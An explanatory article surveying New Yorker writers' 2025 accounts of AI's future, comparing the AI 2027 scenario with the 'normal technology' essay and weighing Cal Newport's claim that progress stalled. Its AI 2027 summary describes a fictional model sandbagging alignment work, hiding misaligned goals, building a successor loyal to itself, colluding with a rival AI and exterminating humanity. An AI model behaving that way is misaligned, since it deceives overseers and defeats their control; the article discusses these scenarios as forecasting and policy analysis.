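# The New Yorker on the future of AI in 2025: AI 2027, normal technology and the claim that progress had slowed

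## The New Yorker's AI coverage in 2025

Writers at *The New Yorker*, an American weekly magazine, wrote about artificial intelligence several times in 2025 and gave incompatible accounts of where it was heading. In one account, AI systems would soon do the research that produces better AI systems (recursive self-improvement), and governments would have little time to react. In another, AI was a normal technology whose effects would depend on its gradual spread through firms, institutions and daily life (diffusion). In a third, progress had slowed, and existing systems were about as good as they would get for a while.

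Four writers wrote the articles discussed here. Joshua Rothman is a staff writer who had earlier profiled Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped found modern AI. Cal Newport is a contributing writer for the magazine and a computer science professor at Georgetown University (NSPR, 2025). Stephen Witt is a journalist who wrote *The Thinking Machine*, a book about the chipmaker Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang. James Somers is a writer and programmer.

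| Date in 2025 | Writer | Article | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Rothman | "Are We Taking A.I. Seriously Enough?" | Whether people outside the industry should be thinking ahead |
| 27 May | Rothman | "Two Paths for A.I." | The scenario "AI 2027" beside the essay "AI as Normal Technology" |
| 12 August | Newport | "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" | Whether progress had slowed |
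| 3 November issue | Witt | "Information Overload" | Data centers and their demand for electricity |
| November issue | Somers | "The Case That A.I. Is Thinking" | Whether what language models do counts as thought |
| December | Newport | "Why A.I. Didn't Transform Our Lives in 2025" | Why AI did not take over office work |

The descriptions of these articles are based on their authors' own accounts, broadcast transcripts and published responses. The exact day in August comes from the blogger jsr6720's *limitions on scaling llm who knew.. this guy*.

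### The basic terms

All of these articles center on large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained to predict text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model, which guesses at each point what comes next. Software compares each guess with the actual text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. After enough repetitions, the model's output reflects a great deal of grammar and fact, since both help with prediction.

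Post-training refines a pretrained model for particular tasks or behavior, such as following instructions or solving math problems. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up.

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. Newport, in *When it Comes to AI*, stresses this against people who imagine a chatbot learning and plotting as it talks. (Newport was partly responding to Somers, who works from a definition of thinking as the use of a compressed model of the world to make predictions. A fixed network could meet that definition.)

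An AI agent is a system that uses a language model and software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The surrounding software gives the model a goal, carries out the action its output specifies, feeds the result back in and repeats. An agent can therefore try another step when one fails, even though the model's network doesn't change. A chatbot can summarize a document or answer a question. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport explains that the hope for agents was that people would assign them whole projects, as they might assign them to an employee. The chief product officer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave the more modest examples of filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

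Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers or users intend. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some people also use "superintelligence" to imply danger. According to Newport's summary in *Study Hacks Blog*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky worries about systems so much smarter than humans that nobody could hope to contain them. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used the word in 2025 for something his company was eager to build. It is clearer to use "superintelligence" for ability alone and treat whether anyone could control such a system as a separate question about alignment.

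### Rothman's two scenarios

Rothman's April essay describes asking an AI system a question about a property. The system at first overestimated the property's size, then corrected its errors when Rothman pointed them out. Rothman supposes that a real-estate lawyer might have done better, though not in three minutes or for two hundred dollars. The blogger jsr6720 quotes this remark in *ai use amongst non technology people*, but thought it foolish to rely on a language model in deciding whether to sell a home. The analysis was fast and cheap, but it needed a reader who already knew how big the property was.

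That same week Rothman discussed the essay on *The New Yorker Radio Hour*, hosted by the magazine's editor, David Remnick. According to WNYC Studios' transcript, *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*, Remnick began by asking what worries Hinton. Rothman replied that if AI makes countries much better at building technical things, the country with the best AI should end up with the best robot army. He then described automated government, in which an AI system decides the length of a criminal sentence or whether somebody qualifies for Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people on low incomes.

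Neither of those government examples requires superintelligence, because an office could hand the decision over to a mediocre system. Some of the harms Rothman had in mind would therefore remain possible even if AI progress had stalled.

Remnick asked why Rothman seemed so calm. Rothman replied that he was "pretty freaked out", but that there was no single answer to how things would go. He described two scenarios. In the first, people are living in a science fiction novel. AI learns to improve itself, so the technology arrives next year or the year after, with little opportunity to intervene. Rothman said that Hinton feared this scenario and that it was real. He thought a functional government would step in, but that the United States did not really have one.

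In the second scenario the technology "just takes a while", and people get a chance to weigh in. They might agree, or legislate, that AI should not cross certain boundaries. Rothman's example was a law against computers that pretend to be adults and prey on children. He did not say how likely either scenario was. He hoped that within a few years people would start to think ahead about a technology, which he said they had never done before.

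Rothman's model for all this was the smartphone, where algorithms already decide which options people see and favor whatever is provocative or alarming. He expected AI to extend this, with computers deciding more and people less. When he suggested learning from what happened with phones, Remnick replied, "We did nothing." Rothman half agreed. His school district was debating a school phone ban, and he was dismayed that the debate had taken until 2025 but encouraged that it was happening at all. He said that people, having been hurt by phones, might decide to avoid greater harm from AI.

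The comparison helps much more with the second scenario than with the first. Apple began selling the iPhone in 2007, so Rothman's district was taking up the question about eighteen years later. A public that learns at that speed can still set limits on a technology that takes decades to spread. If AI is improving itself within a year or two, people would have to act before they had seen most of the harm, and the history of phones has no example of that.

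Remnick also worried that Rothman's plan left the job of moral philosopher to the executives and scientists building the technology. Rothman conceded that this was happening by default, and said people in other lines of work should say what they want from AI. Some people in the industry think schools could disappear, he said, and it falls to teachers and parents to say that they don't want that. Remnick thought people felt powerless before something so complex. The only evidence Rothman offered to the contrary was the debate over phones.

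"Two Paths for A.I.", which followed in May, took up much the same fork, this time with a published forecast on each side.

### Witt on Nvidia, Huang and Hinton

Witt, the other guest on that April broadcast, discussed the hardware. He explained that when someone asks ChatGPT for a picture or an essay, the request goes to a warehouse full of computers running on Nvidia chips. Nvidia had spent its first two decades as a second-tier company making equipment for video games. Its chips use parallel computing, which splits a mathematical problem into many pieces and solves them at the same time. Nobody, including Nvidia, had foreseen that neural networks would need this kind of computing.

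The turning point in Witt's account came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky of the University of Toronto trained a neural network in his bedroom on two retail gaming cards. Its results drew other researchers to Nvidia's chips, and most have kept using them. Witt said that scientists who try a competitor's product tend to find that it is too slow or that they would have to rewrite a million lines of code. He estimated that without Nvidia the field would be about ten years behind. That estimate is more speculative than his account of researchers' dependence on Nvidia, because another chipmaker might have filled the gap sooner.

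Witt had asked Huang about the dangers of AI in every interview, and Huang did not enjoy it. When Witt played him a 1964 clip of the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke predicting that machines might become smarter than people, Huang started screaming at him. Witt said that Huang regards AI as the greatest thing since electricity and considers Hinton's warnings ridiculous. Huang thinks arguing against AI is as pointless as arguing against electricity, the industrial revolution or agriculture. Hinton, by contrast, left a job at Google to warn the public full time, but Witt thought that "Jensen's winning."

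Huang, as Witt describes him, has no doubts about the power of AI. He expects it to enter robots within five to ten years, and when Remnick asked which jobs would go, Witt answered, "All of them." Hinton doesn't think anyone can stop the technology, either. On The New Yorker's page for Rothman's earlier interview with him, Hinton grants that a layperson might reasonably wish AI would go away, but says it won't, because it is too useful. He wants young researchers to work on an alignment question, whether people can prevent AI from ever wanting to take over.

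The comparison with electricity supports a point Hinton already accepts, that AI is unstoppable. That doesn't show that AI is safe, and Witt relayed no argument from Huang about safety itself, though Huang might make a better case in his own words. Huang also sells the chips, while Hinton, according to the same page, no longer has a financial stake in AI's success. Witt himself does not seem to share Huang's calm. In *Is AI Too Big to Fail or Too Dangerous to Succeed?*, an episode of the podcast Offline with Jon Favreau, he discussed a "dire warning" he wrote for the *New York Times* about an AI prompt that could end the world.

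### Data centers and the price of electricity

Witt went inside data-center warehouses for his November article. *Center Stage*, in the newsletter NextDraft, highlighted the article's point that a single data center can use as much electricity as Philadelphia. The blogger Manton Reece (2025) found little new information in the article but thought it conveyed the scale.

The fullest response is the Engineering Ethics Blog's *Can We Afford to Power AI?* (2025), which describes Witt's reporting in some detail. Witt toured sites belonging to CoreWeave, the leading independent operator of data centers in the United States. Each building holds racks of thousands of "nodes", each with four water-cooled graphics processors. Operators run them at top speed and treat saving energy as secondary. Both training and inference (answering users' queries) consume power, and training seems to draw it in more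 intense bursts.

Demand for electricity in America had barely grown for a long time, and utilities planned for that to continue. Power stations and transmission lines take years to plan and build, but the surge in demand from data centers became clear only in the last couple of years. Witt cites a Bloomberg analysis showing that wholesale electricity costs near data centers had about doubled in five years. That figure doesn't isolate the data centers' share of the increase, and the wholesale price is only one part of a household's bill. The blogger also fears that operators who cannot get power in America will move to countries where it is cheaper, such as China, which still relies heavily on coal.

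Witt considers whether efficiency could relieve the pressure and brings in Jevons's paradox, that using a resource more efficiently can lead people to use more of it in total. The blogger's example is electric lighting, which better bulbs and generators made cheap enough for everyone to want. The paradox had a test of sorts in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that needed far less computing to train. Investors concluded that the world would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Witt said in the April broadcast that the company had made it all back within weeks. By early November it was worth more than $5 trillion. This is what one would expect to see if the paradox held, but it is indirect evidence because share prices measure what investors expect.

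Witt also compares the boom to the building of American railroads in the nineteenth century, which took an even larger share of national output and ended in overbuilding and a crash. The comparison is a warning to investors, but it gives little indication of whether AI will keep improving, since the railroads kept carrying freight after their shareholders lost their money. Witt's point that developers could exhaust the usable supply of human text in less than a decade is more relevant to AI's progress, because a shortage would limit pretraining, which relies on that text and is one of the main ways models have improved.

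The subject has since moved into politics. By August 2026, according to The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*, New York had passed a moratorium on new data centers and fourteen other states had considered restrictions. Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill for a national moratorium to allow time for research and public input. In another episode that month, *Erin Brockovich Takes on Data Centers*, the environmental campaigner described complaints about noise, lost farmland and rising utility bills. This looks much like the public intervention Rothman had hoped for, although the laws govern where companies may build, not what their AI systems may do.

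### The Festival conversation

On 24 December 2025 the magazine's politics podcast, *The Political Scene*, released a conversation about AI between Newport and two other writers, Charles Duhigg and Anna Wiener. Tyler Foggatt had moderated it before an audience at the New Yorker Festival that fall. The description of the episode, *How Should We Approach A.I. in 2026?* (2025), lists among its topics the gap between Silicon Valley's sweeping claims and what generative AI could do at the time, and people's use of the technology for work, creativity and emotional support. The speakers also discussed AI's most immediate political consequences, which the description suggests may be the hardest part to grapple with.

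## "Two Paths for A.I." and the two forecasts it compared

Rothman's essay of 27 May 2025, written for a general audience, compared two reports from the previous month. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI's large effects to take decades.

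### How AI speeds up AI research in the scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with a team called the AI Futures Project. Its other members were the forecaster Eli Lifland, the Center for AI Policy's founder Thomas Larsen, the Harvard student Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' material as a readable story. They predict that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They dated the events in the scenario so that others could later judge who had been right.

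AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025, AI agents can order a burrito or add up a budget spreadsheet, but they are too unreliable to be widely used. OpenBrain concentrates on coding agents because these speed up its own research. By March 2027 it has a "superhuman coder", a system that can do the best human coder's job in AI research, only faster, and is cheap enough to run as many copies. It still lacks research taste, the judgment about which experiments are worth running. OpenBrain trains it on open research problems, with thousands of copies working together, and by September a successor called Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human.

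The March 2027 date comes mostly from extending a trend. The evaluation group METR measured how long people take to do the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, and found that this length doubled every seven months over 2019–2025 and every four months from 2024. According to the part of the scenario that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI 2027 starts with half-hour tasks and a doubling time of four months, makes each doubling 15% easier than the last, and stops at tasks that take a bit more than a year.

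It takes about twelve doublings to get from half-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours. At a steady four months each, that would take four years. If each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before, it would take just under two, so assuming that the trend will speed up cuts the wait roughly in half. AI 2027 suggests that the trend will speed up because, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks, and because AI will have partly automated the research. These reasons are much less solid than the measured trend.

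### The research multiplier

AI 2027 measures how much AI speeds up AI research with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". This is the amount of algorithmic progress a company makes with AI's help, divided by the amount it would have made in the same time without AI. At a multiplier of 10, one month yields ten months of ordinary algorithmic progress. In the scenario, the multiplier grows as follows.

| Date in the scenario | State of OpenBrain's AI | Multiplier |
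|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the top research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish, but it applies only to progress in algorithms. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal pace. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress about five times faster.

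The multiplier also describes the speed of research and does not change the limits of what research can find. AI 2027 gives the example of a training cost that has been halving every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but if only five to ten more halvings were possible, researchers would reach the limit within about five weeks.

*AI 2027* accounts for bottlenecks. In its scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed in March 2027, but its algorithmic progress is only four times faster because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labor.

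Even so, the forecast depends heavily on the multipliers. AI 2027 guesses that humans alone would need about 42 months to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. It has the multiplier rise from 5 to 25 over that stretch, which cuts the wait to about four months. If the true multipliers were a fifth as large, the same arithmetic would give about 21 months. AI 2027 allows for errors of this size, treating it as plausible that the events of 2027 could happen up to about five times slower or faster.

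### The race with China and the two endings

China starts the scenario short of chips. In mid-2026 it has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government begins merging the country's AI research into one effort, and in February 2027 its spies steal the weights of Agent-2. The US retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little damage. By late summer DeepCent is two months behind.

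Because of this race, nobody stops when the warning signs appear. OpenBrain's training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks and can check honesty only in a few narrow areas, so Agent-4 ends up with goals that differ from the ones its developers wrote down. Researchers then notice that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment work, almost as if it had been holding back. Tools for inspecting its internal activity also flag topics such as deception and takeover. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 until it understands the problem, but the evidence is circumstantial, and a pause could give China the lead. A committee of company and government representatives must decide.

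In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. Officials come to depend on the successor's advice, and the economy booms. The American and Chinese systems negotiate a peace that is really a bargain between themselves. In mid-2030, the AI that results from this bargain uses biological weapons to kill almost everyone.

In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives up its lead to rebuild from an older model whose reasoning people can read. Its later systems are aligned, the United States and China sign a treaty negotiated by their AIs, and most people become comfortable, but a very small group controls the AIs. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending. *AI 2027* presents slowing down as the better choice but recommends neither ending as a plan.

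The title "AI 2027" has misled people about the forecast. According to a note added in November 2025, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year at the time of publication, but their medians were somewhat later, ranging from 2028 to 2030 for the superhuman coder.

### The normal technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, and they consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They argue that change will be slow because four stages lie between a new method and its effects on society, each with its own speed limits. Narayanan gives an example of each stage in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website. The account of these limits comes mainly from a companion piece by Narayanan and Kapoor (2025),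 *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Unsolved research problems |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | The gap between a capable model and a useful product |
| Adoption | People and firms begin to use the products | Individuals making simple apps | The time users need to learn |
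| Diffusion | Organizations and institutions adapt | Extreme personalization | Structural and legal change, which often needs collective action |

These limits can hold even when the technology is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor write that hardly anyone was using ChatGPT's "thinking" models nearly a year after the first ones came out, until OpenAI made the software choose a model automatically. That was a problem with the product, and a redesign eased it. Limits at the last stage can be much harder to remove. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks have become obvious. A better model would do little for an institution that has put off modernizing for decades.

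The same reasoning separates an AI system's capability from its power. Capability is what the system could do if someone let it. Its power also depends on what people allow it to do and on which resources it can reach. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the system, so that it cannot remove them by improving its own design. (This is also why recursive self-improvement worries them much less than it worries Kokotajlo's team.)

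Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can control AI without first solving alignment. An office that lets an AI agent draft payments but not send them has some protection whatever the agent's goals are. They think control of this general kind requires no scientific breakthrough and isn't particularly hard. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing for a hospital or a bank that buys AI from another company. It is weaker for the scenario in *AI 2027*, where the company that builds each new system is also its first customer. OpenBrain doesn't need to wait for courts or regulators before it puts Agent-4 to work on its own research, and it even puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity. The external limits exist at first, but people remove them one at a time because the system is useful and a competitor is close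 behind. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that people could refuse to remove them. Whether they would refuse under that much pressure is a question about institutions that the four stages don't settle.

For policy, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means helping institutions react quickly to harms nobody foresaw, instead of relying on prediction or trying to prevent every harm. They point out that AI companions and the harmful effects of flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people predicted did not happen. They also say that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 was "eerily accurate" about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as Kokotajlo conceded. According to *AI 2027*, however, the 2021 scenario did foresee at least one political response, sweeping controls on exports of AI chips.

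The drastic measures the essay opposes are those that assume superintelligent AI would be hard to control. Narayanan and Kapoor think these would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. A review in the online law journal Jotwell points out that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and labor displacement.

### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

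Narayanan and Kapoor avoid dated scenarios, but they make a testable prediction that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform" trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think few real-world cognitive tasks are like chess, where a computer's speed gives it an overwhelming advantage. Forecasting has a fairly simple computational structure, so a well-trained team should already predict almost as well as the available data allows.

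Alexander objected that humans evolved on the savanna, where nothing selected for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think they forecast as well as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this misses their point, because they count people's training and tools, including AI, as part of human ability. Better AI may therefore raise human ability along with AI's own.

That reply clears up the misunderstanding but makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team may use the best AI, the question becomes whether people add anything to it, rather than whether the AI beats people working with ordinary software. The word "meaningfully" also makes testing harder, because the same result can look very small or very large. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, uses sports to explain this. Leagues work hard to match teams evenly and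 keep the outcome uncertain, so even a very good forecaster has little room to stand out.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since found that AI was more persuasive than skilled and highly motivated people. This counts against the spirit of the prediction about persuasion, though being more persuasive than humans is not the same as getting people to act against their own interests.

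### Whether there is a middle position

Others besides The New Yorker compared the two forecasts. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor compare their essay with *AI 2027* and call the two the most widely discussed frameworks for thinking about AI's future. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly drew a looser contrast, presenting the normal technology essay as an alternative to the belief that a singularity is just around the corner. In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson wrote that the normal technology case seemed to fit much of the evidence, since economic growth was average and unemployment was under 5 percent. These figures do fit that case, but they barely help distinguish it from *AI 2027*, which has most of its upheaval starting in 2027.

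Many people looked for a position between the two forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this is surprisingly hard. They describe the two reports as coherent worldviews with different accounts of how technology affects society, and warn that mixing them may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They accept that this means that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale.

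"AI as Normal Technology" also rejects the skeptic label, arguing that its view could count as skeptical only in the Silicon Valley bubble. It compares AI to electricity, and its expectations for AI's effect on labor are toward the aggressive end of the range among economists who study the subject. It suggests that readers looking for moderation may find that the essay already is the middle ground.

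They seem right about the skepticism. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, took Narayanan's comments to imply that systems that could replace people in much of their work would arrive gradually over the next few decades. The writer worried about having misread the view, but if this reading is even roughly correct, the two reports disagree more about how fast and in what way the change will happen than about whether it will be large.

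The warning against mixing is less persuasive, partly because Narayanan and Kapoor say in the same guide that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that it is coherent to accept one set without the other. Someone could therefore believe that hospitals will take decades to absorb AI and also that an AI company could lose control of a system it uses internally. Some beliefs do conflict, since nobody can consistently call superintelligence an incoherent idea and also expect it in December 2027. But AI 2027 also includes plenty of slow diffusion. Bureaucracy delays the Pentagon's use of OpenBrain's models in late 2026, and in 2028 new medicines still move slowly through the regulator even though a superintelligence is inventing them.

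### What a two-way contrast leaves out

The two reports have different aims, although side by side they look like rival forecasts of the same kind. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that they aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027* and that their story is not a recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" as a description of AI, a prediction about it and a prescription for how to treat it. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look pretty much like 2025, and when pressed about 2035 or 2045 they declined to give a scenario. They think people and institutions can still bring about radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. A comparison on vividness or precision will therefore favor *AI 2027*, whatever the merits of the arguments.

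The contrast also leaves out the possibility that AI could advance very quickly but governments decide not to let it. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later proposal from the *AI 2027* team, describes such a path. As Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox summarize it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of work on alignment. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. This path is slower than the 2025 scenario but still not normal, since the economy would roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

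Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain in *AI as Social Technology* that writers of speculative nonfiction about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) treat it less as a technology than as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve the impurities of human institutions and leave only progress. This criticism applies to the scenario's later years, when AI advisers manage mass unemployment so skillfully that people are happy to be replaced. It applies less to the earlier chapters, where office politics and rivalry between governments drive much of the plot.

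Both reports describe futures in which AI gets much better. Kokotajlo's team expects improvement to accelerate, and Narayanan and Kapoor write about a world with AI far more advanced than today's. Narayanan and Kapoor have cautioned readers who warmed to their essay after a disappointing release from OpenAI, because their case for slow effects does not depend on capabilities stalling. In his August article, Newport considered the possibility that AI might stop getting much better.

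## Cal Newport's case that AI progress had slowed

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people hoped for a leap like the ones GPT-3 and GPT-4 had brought. Newport thought the result was "just fine". It was slightly better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. Within days, more than 4,000 ChatGPT users had signed a petition to bring back an older model, GPT-4o. The heads of AI companies had been making enormous claims. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude, had said that half of entry-level office jobs might disappear within one to five years. In his August article, Newport asked whether AI might already be about as good as it would get for a while.

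Newport writes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were much better than their predecessors because OpenAI made them larger and pretrained them on more text. After GPT-4, companies kept scaling up, but each increase brought a smaller gain in ability. In the fall of 2024 they turned to post-training, which produced models such as o1, o3-mini and o3-mini-high that did better on particular benchmarks. Newport considered these gains real but too narrow to produce the advances executives were forecasting. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, told him that few companies seemed to find the 2025 models much more useful than the 2024 ones.

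Newport compares GPT-3 to a sedan and GPT-4 to a sports car. When no faster car followed, the industry turned to post-training, which he likens to tuning the cars it had. The comparison is easy to grasp, but it implies that post-training can improve a model only so much, since a tuned sedan is still a sedan. Much of Newport's case depends on whether such a limit exists, which is an empirical question.

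### The curve that progress was supposed to follow

In WUSF's *Bubbling questions about the limitations of AI* (2025), Newport told NPR that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had matched a curve from a 2020 paper, but that progress after GPT-4 "fell off that curve and got a lot flatter".

The curve is a scaling law, an observed pattern linking a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes and measured this error, called loss, on text not used in training. Researchers calculate loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next, then averaging the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss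 of zero.

If the model is the right size and has enough data, its loss L depends on the computing power C used in training roughly as follows, where C₀ is a constant:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. A hundred times as much cuts it by about 21%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much.

Newport's description of the curve as "very steep" is misleading, because diminishing returns were part of the law from the start. The law impressed people because it held so regularly over eight orders of magnitude of computing power, and because useful abilities kept appearing as the loss fell. It does not predict which abilities will appear or when.

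"Fell off the curve" could therefore mean that loss stopped falling as predicted, or that it fell as predicted but models gained less ability from it than before, and these claims need different evidence. Newport mostly makes the second claim in his post, while his radio remark sounds more like the first.

### How GPT-5 compared with the trend

*No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, replied to Newport's article and to similar ones in *New Scientist* and the *Financial Times*. Its main complaint was that people were comparing GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology.

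Scores on some of the benchmarks also had little room left to rise. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, so no later model could repeat that jump. On SWE-bench Verified, a harder test of real programming problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%.

The task lengths that METR measures avoid this problem because they have no maximum. Obsolete gives these figures for a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time:

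| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |

The research group Epoch AI calculates that the time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and considers both gains consistent with the long-term trend. Obsolete concedes that the smaller second gain suggests a relative slowdown. That concedes too much, because the second gain also took five months less. On Epoch AI's figures, the time horizon doubled slightly faster in the second period, about every 6.2 months compared with about every 6.6 months in the first.

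This is strong evidence against a general stall, but the tasks are mostly programming, where companies had concentrated their post-training. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* also places GPT-5 on METR's trend, but adds METR's warning that agents often write working code that still needs cleaning up before anyone can use it. A post from that month, read out on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025), found that progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps. Newport was right that GPT-5 wasn't a leap over the models just before it.

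Narayanan and Kapoor, whose case that AI's effects will be slow doesn't depend on progress stalling, objected to how people had reacted. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they question the evidence behind any view of where AI is heading that one product update can change. They add that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against their own view either. They see GPT-5 as a sign that developers were shifting emphasis from models to products, and note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had sometimes said its purpose was usability.

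### What OpenAI's loss figures show

In 2025, nobody outside the AI companies could check Newport's account of pretraining, because the companies kept their loss figures secret. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) as a step toward shared safety standards.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports losses of 0.902 to 0.904 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. The probability that the models typically gave the correct next token therefore rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4, then barely changed for two years.

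The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Newport had reported something very similar.

But the flat stretch ended six months after Newport's article. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI has since reached a loss below 0.8, and Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics.

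The machine learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, denies that there was ever a plateau. He thinks pretraining kept improving but was boring, so people paid attention to other things. GPT-4.5 offers some support for this, since its loss was about 0.876, clearly below GPT-4's. Raschka also wants to see the same figures plotted against computing power. That plot is needed to judge Newport's stronger claim, because a flat line over time could mean either that larger training runs had stopped producing gains or that OpenAI was putting its effort elsewhere.

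The measurements also have problems. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample from its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but mentions that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. If each newer token holds more text, it is harder to predict, which would make the flat stretch look flatter than it was.

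### How much post-training achieved

The weakest step in Newport's argument is inferring from the companies' turn to post-training that gains became incremental. Jared Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling law and was by then Anthropic's chief science officer, provided evidence against this inference in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki. He warns that loss measures only the pretrained model and leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which a model practices tasks and training rewards its successes.

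To show how much this leaves out, Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Faisal reports the figures:

| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

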